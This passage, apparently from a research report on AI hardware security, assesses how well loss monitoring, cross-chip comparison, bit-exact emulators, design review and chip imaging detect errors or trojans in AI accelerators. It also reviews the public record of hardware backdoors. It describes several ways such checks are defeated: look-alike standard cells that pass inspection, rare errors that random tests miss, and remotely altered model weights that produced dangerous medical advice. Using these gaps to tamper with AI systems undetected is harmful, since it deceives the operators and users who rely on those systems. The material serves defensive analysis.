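| Watching the loss | 25% of known faulty GPUs; 16% of injected errors | Unlikely | Unlikely, and no unaffected run to compare with |

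Comparing identical devices has the best record of catching accidental faults, but it cannot detect an alteration that all of them share. An operator who chose checks only by their past success would therefore miss such an alteration. Comparing a device with a different design or with software can detect it, but this method has no measured detection rate.

None of these checks identifies the cause of an error. Aegis once raised an alarm that Lei and colleagues traced to a bug in the training software, which had written data to the wrong part of memory. A deliberate error could set off the same alarm, and engineers would still have to work out whether the cause was a bug, a hardware defect or sabotage.

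### Comparing a chip with software

Checking a chip's results against those of another design is difficult because the results can differ even when both chips work correctly. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that different generations of NVIDIA's matrix units can return different results for the same multiplication. The manufacturers leave much of this behaviour undocumented.

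One reason chips that work as designed can return different results is that they keep different numbers of bits while adding up products. The A100, an NVIDIA GPU, lines up the products in a window of 26 bits, 24 of them after the binary point, and drops whatever does not fit. Suppose the largest product is 1 and four others are 2^−25 each. The A100 drops all four and returns 1. A chip that kept one more bit would return 1 + 2^−23, or about 1.00000012.

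A software model that copies these details can remove the disagreement. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes an emulator that predicts every bit of a language model's intermediate results on several generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Most tests covered separate parts of Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, but one covered a pass through all 36 of its main blocks. Comparing a chip's results with the emulator's would reveal even an error in the last bit, including one that every chip shares. Checking a whole training run this way would probably be far too slow, so an operator would have to check samples.

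The reference has to be independent of the error, and it may not be. The NVIDIA models were built by feeding the GPUs specially chosen inputs, adjusting the software to match, comparing the two on about ten million random inputs, and repeating the process until every bit agreed. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends this kind of modelling to five AMD GPUs. If the chips shared an error that occurred often enough to appear in these tests, the researchers might copy it into the model as one more undocumented feature. Without an official specification, they would have little basis for calling it wrong.

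Random tests would probably miss a rare error. By the rule of three, ten million clean random tests put an upper limit of about one in three million on the error rate. They would have about a 0.2% chance of hitting an error confined to one pair of 16-bit inputs. If they missed it, the model would be correct for those inputs and could expose the error later, if somebody used it to check the affected calculation.

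### Inspection and design review

A manufacturing defect in one chip is absent from the design files, so the record of such defects provides no evidence about whether a design review would catch a trojan. The Pentium flaw is more relevant because it was in the design and escaped Intel's checks before release. But it was a single honest mistake, and the tests may have contained the same false assumption as the design. An outsider's alteration could conflict with the designers' assumptions and fail their tests.

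*FINN-Tro* (2026) tests this stage directly by inserting trojans into an accelerator while an automated tool turns a trained neural network into a circuit. The tool's normal checks did not reveal the trojans. On real hardware, one small board with a reprogrammable chip, they reduced the network's accuracy but barely changed its speed. The study leaves larger networks, and dedicated checkers that might catch such changes, to future work. Its result therefore exposes a gap in one design tool, but is weak evidence about the reviews done before a data-centre GPU is built.

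Physical inspection checks a finished chip for differences from its design. Dorschel and colleagues studied electron-microscope images of four chips with feature sizes from 90 to 28 nanometres. Their method compares the positions of the vertical connections in each standard cell, a ready-made block used to build chips. It found every altered cell that an earlier team had planted in these chips as a test.

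In all four chips, the team also found pairs of cells that perform different logic but look the same in the images. The problem was worst at the smallest feature size, and today's AI accelerators have much smaller features. The team used such cells to build a trojan in a small processor core, and it would have passed the inspection.

Dorschel and colleagues assume that the original design is trustworthy and that the attacker only swaps one standard cell for another. They did not test whether electrical measurements would expose the swap, and they note that more expensive imaging might. Designers can also avoid the look-alike cells without adding much chip area or losing much speed. Studying accidental faults could not have shown any of this, because operators find those faults through the wrong results they produce.

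### The public record of hardware trojans

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a trojan in the datapath of a deployed AI chip. Evidence of hardware trojans in chips of any kind is also thin. Schneier (2018), in *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level*, quotes researchers who knew of no reported hardware trojan in practice. Tech Design Forum, in *Hardware trojan attacks and countermeasures*, likewise knows of no publicly disclosed case in which someone deployed a trojan without the chip designer's knowledge. The examples it accepts are backdoors that designers put into their own chips and failed to protect.

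The disputed cases do not involve arithmetic either. In 2012, Cambridge University researchers announced that they had found a secret backdoor in an American military chip made in China. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) quotes the researchers' claim that the manufacturer had inserted the backdoor and that they had extracted its key. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip* reports that some people soon doubted whether the story deserved the attention. Even if the claim was right, the backdoor gave access to the chip and did not make it miscalculate.

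In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese spies had implanted backdoors in motherboards used by several large customers, all of whom denied it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* observes that most reports of hardware backdoors lead to similar disputes that are never publicly resolved.

Recent headlines about hacked AI hardware describe a different kind of attack. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026), a CNN report from October 2026, covers research by the security company Eclypsium. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes that research as a demonstration carried out with NVIDIA.

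*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that researchers changed a model's weights remotely. One altered model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. NVIDIA replied that strong protection of memory access prevents this attack. The circuits calculated correctly, but with altered weights, so comparing the weights with a clean copy could reveal the change but would not reveal a trojan in the datapath.

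*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists GPU memory exploits, firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips as current threats to AI hardware. In one case, researchers at the University of Toronto reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in GPU memory. This shows how much damage one well-chosen error can do, but the damage was obvious, and the error was in memory rather than in arithmetic.

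The absence of confirmed datapath trojans is stronger evidence against some kinds than others. If a trojan had caused large, frequent errors across many chips, many independent users would have had a chance to notice. A trojan in a single chip could have escaped detailed diagnosis, as most of Google's defective chips do. An operator that replaces a faulty GPU has solved its immediate problem and has little reason to pay to investigate whether somebody caused the fault on purpose.
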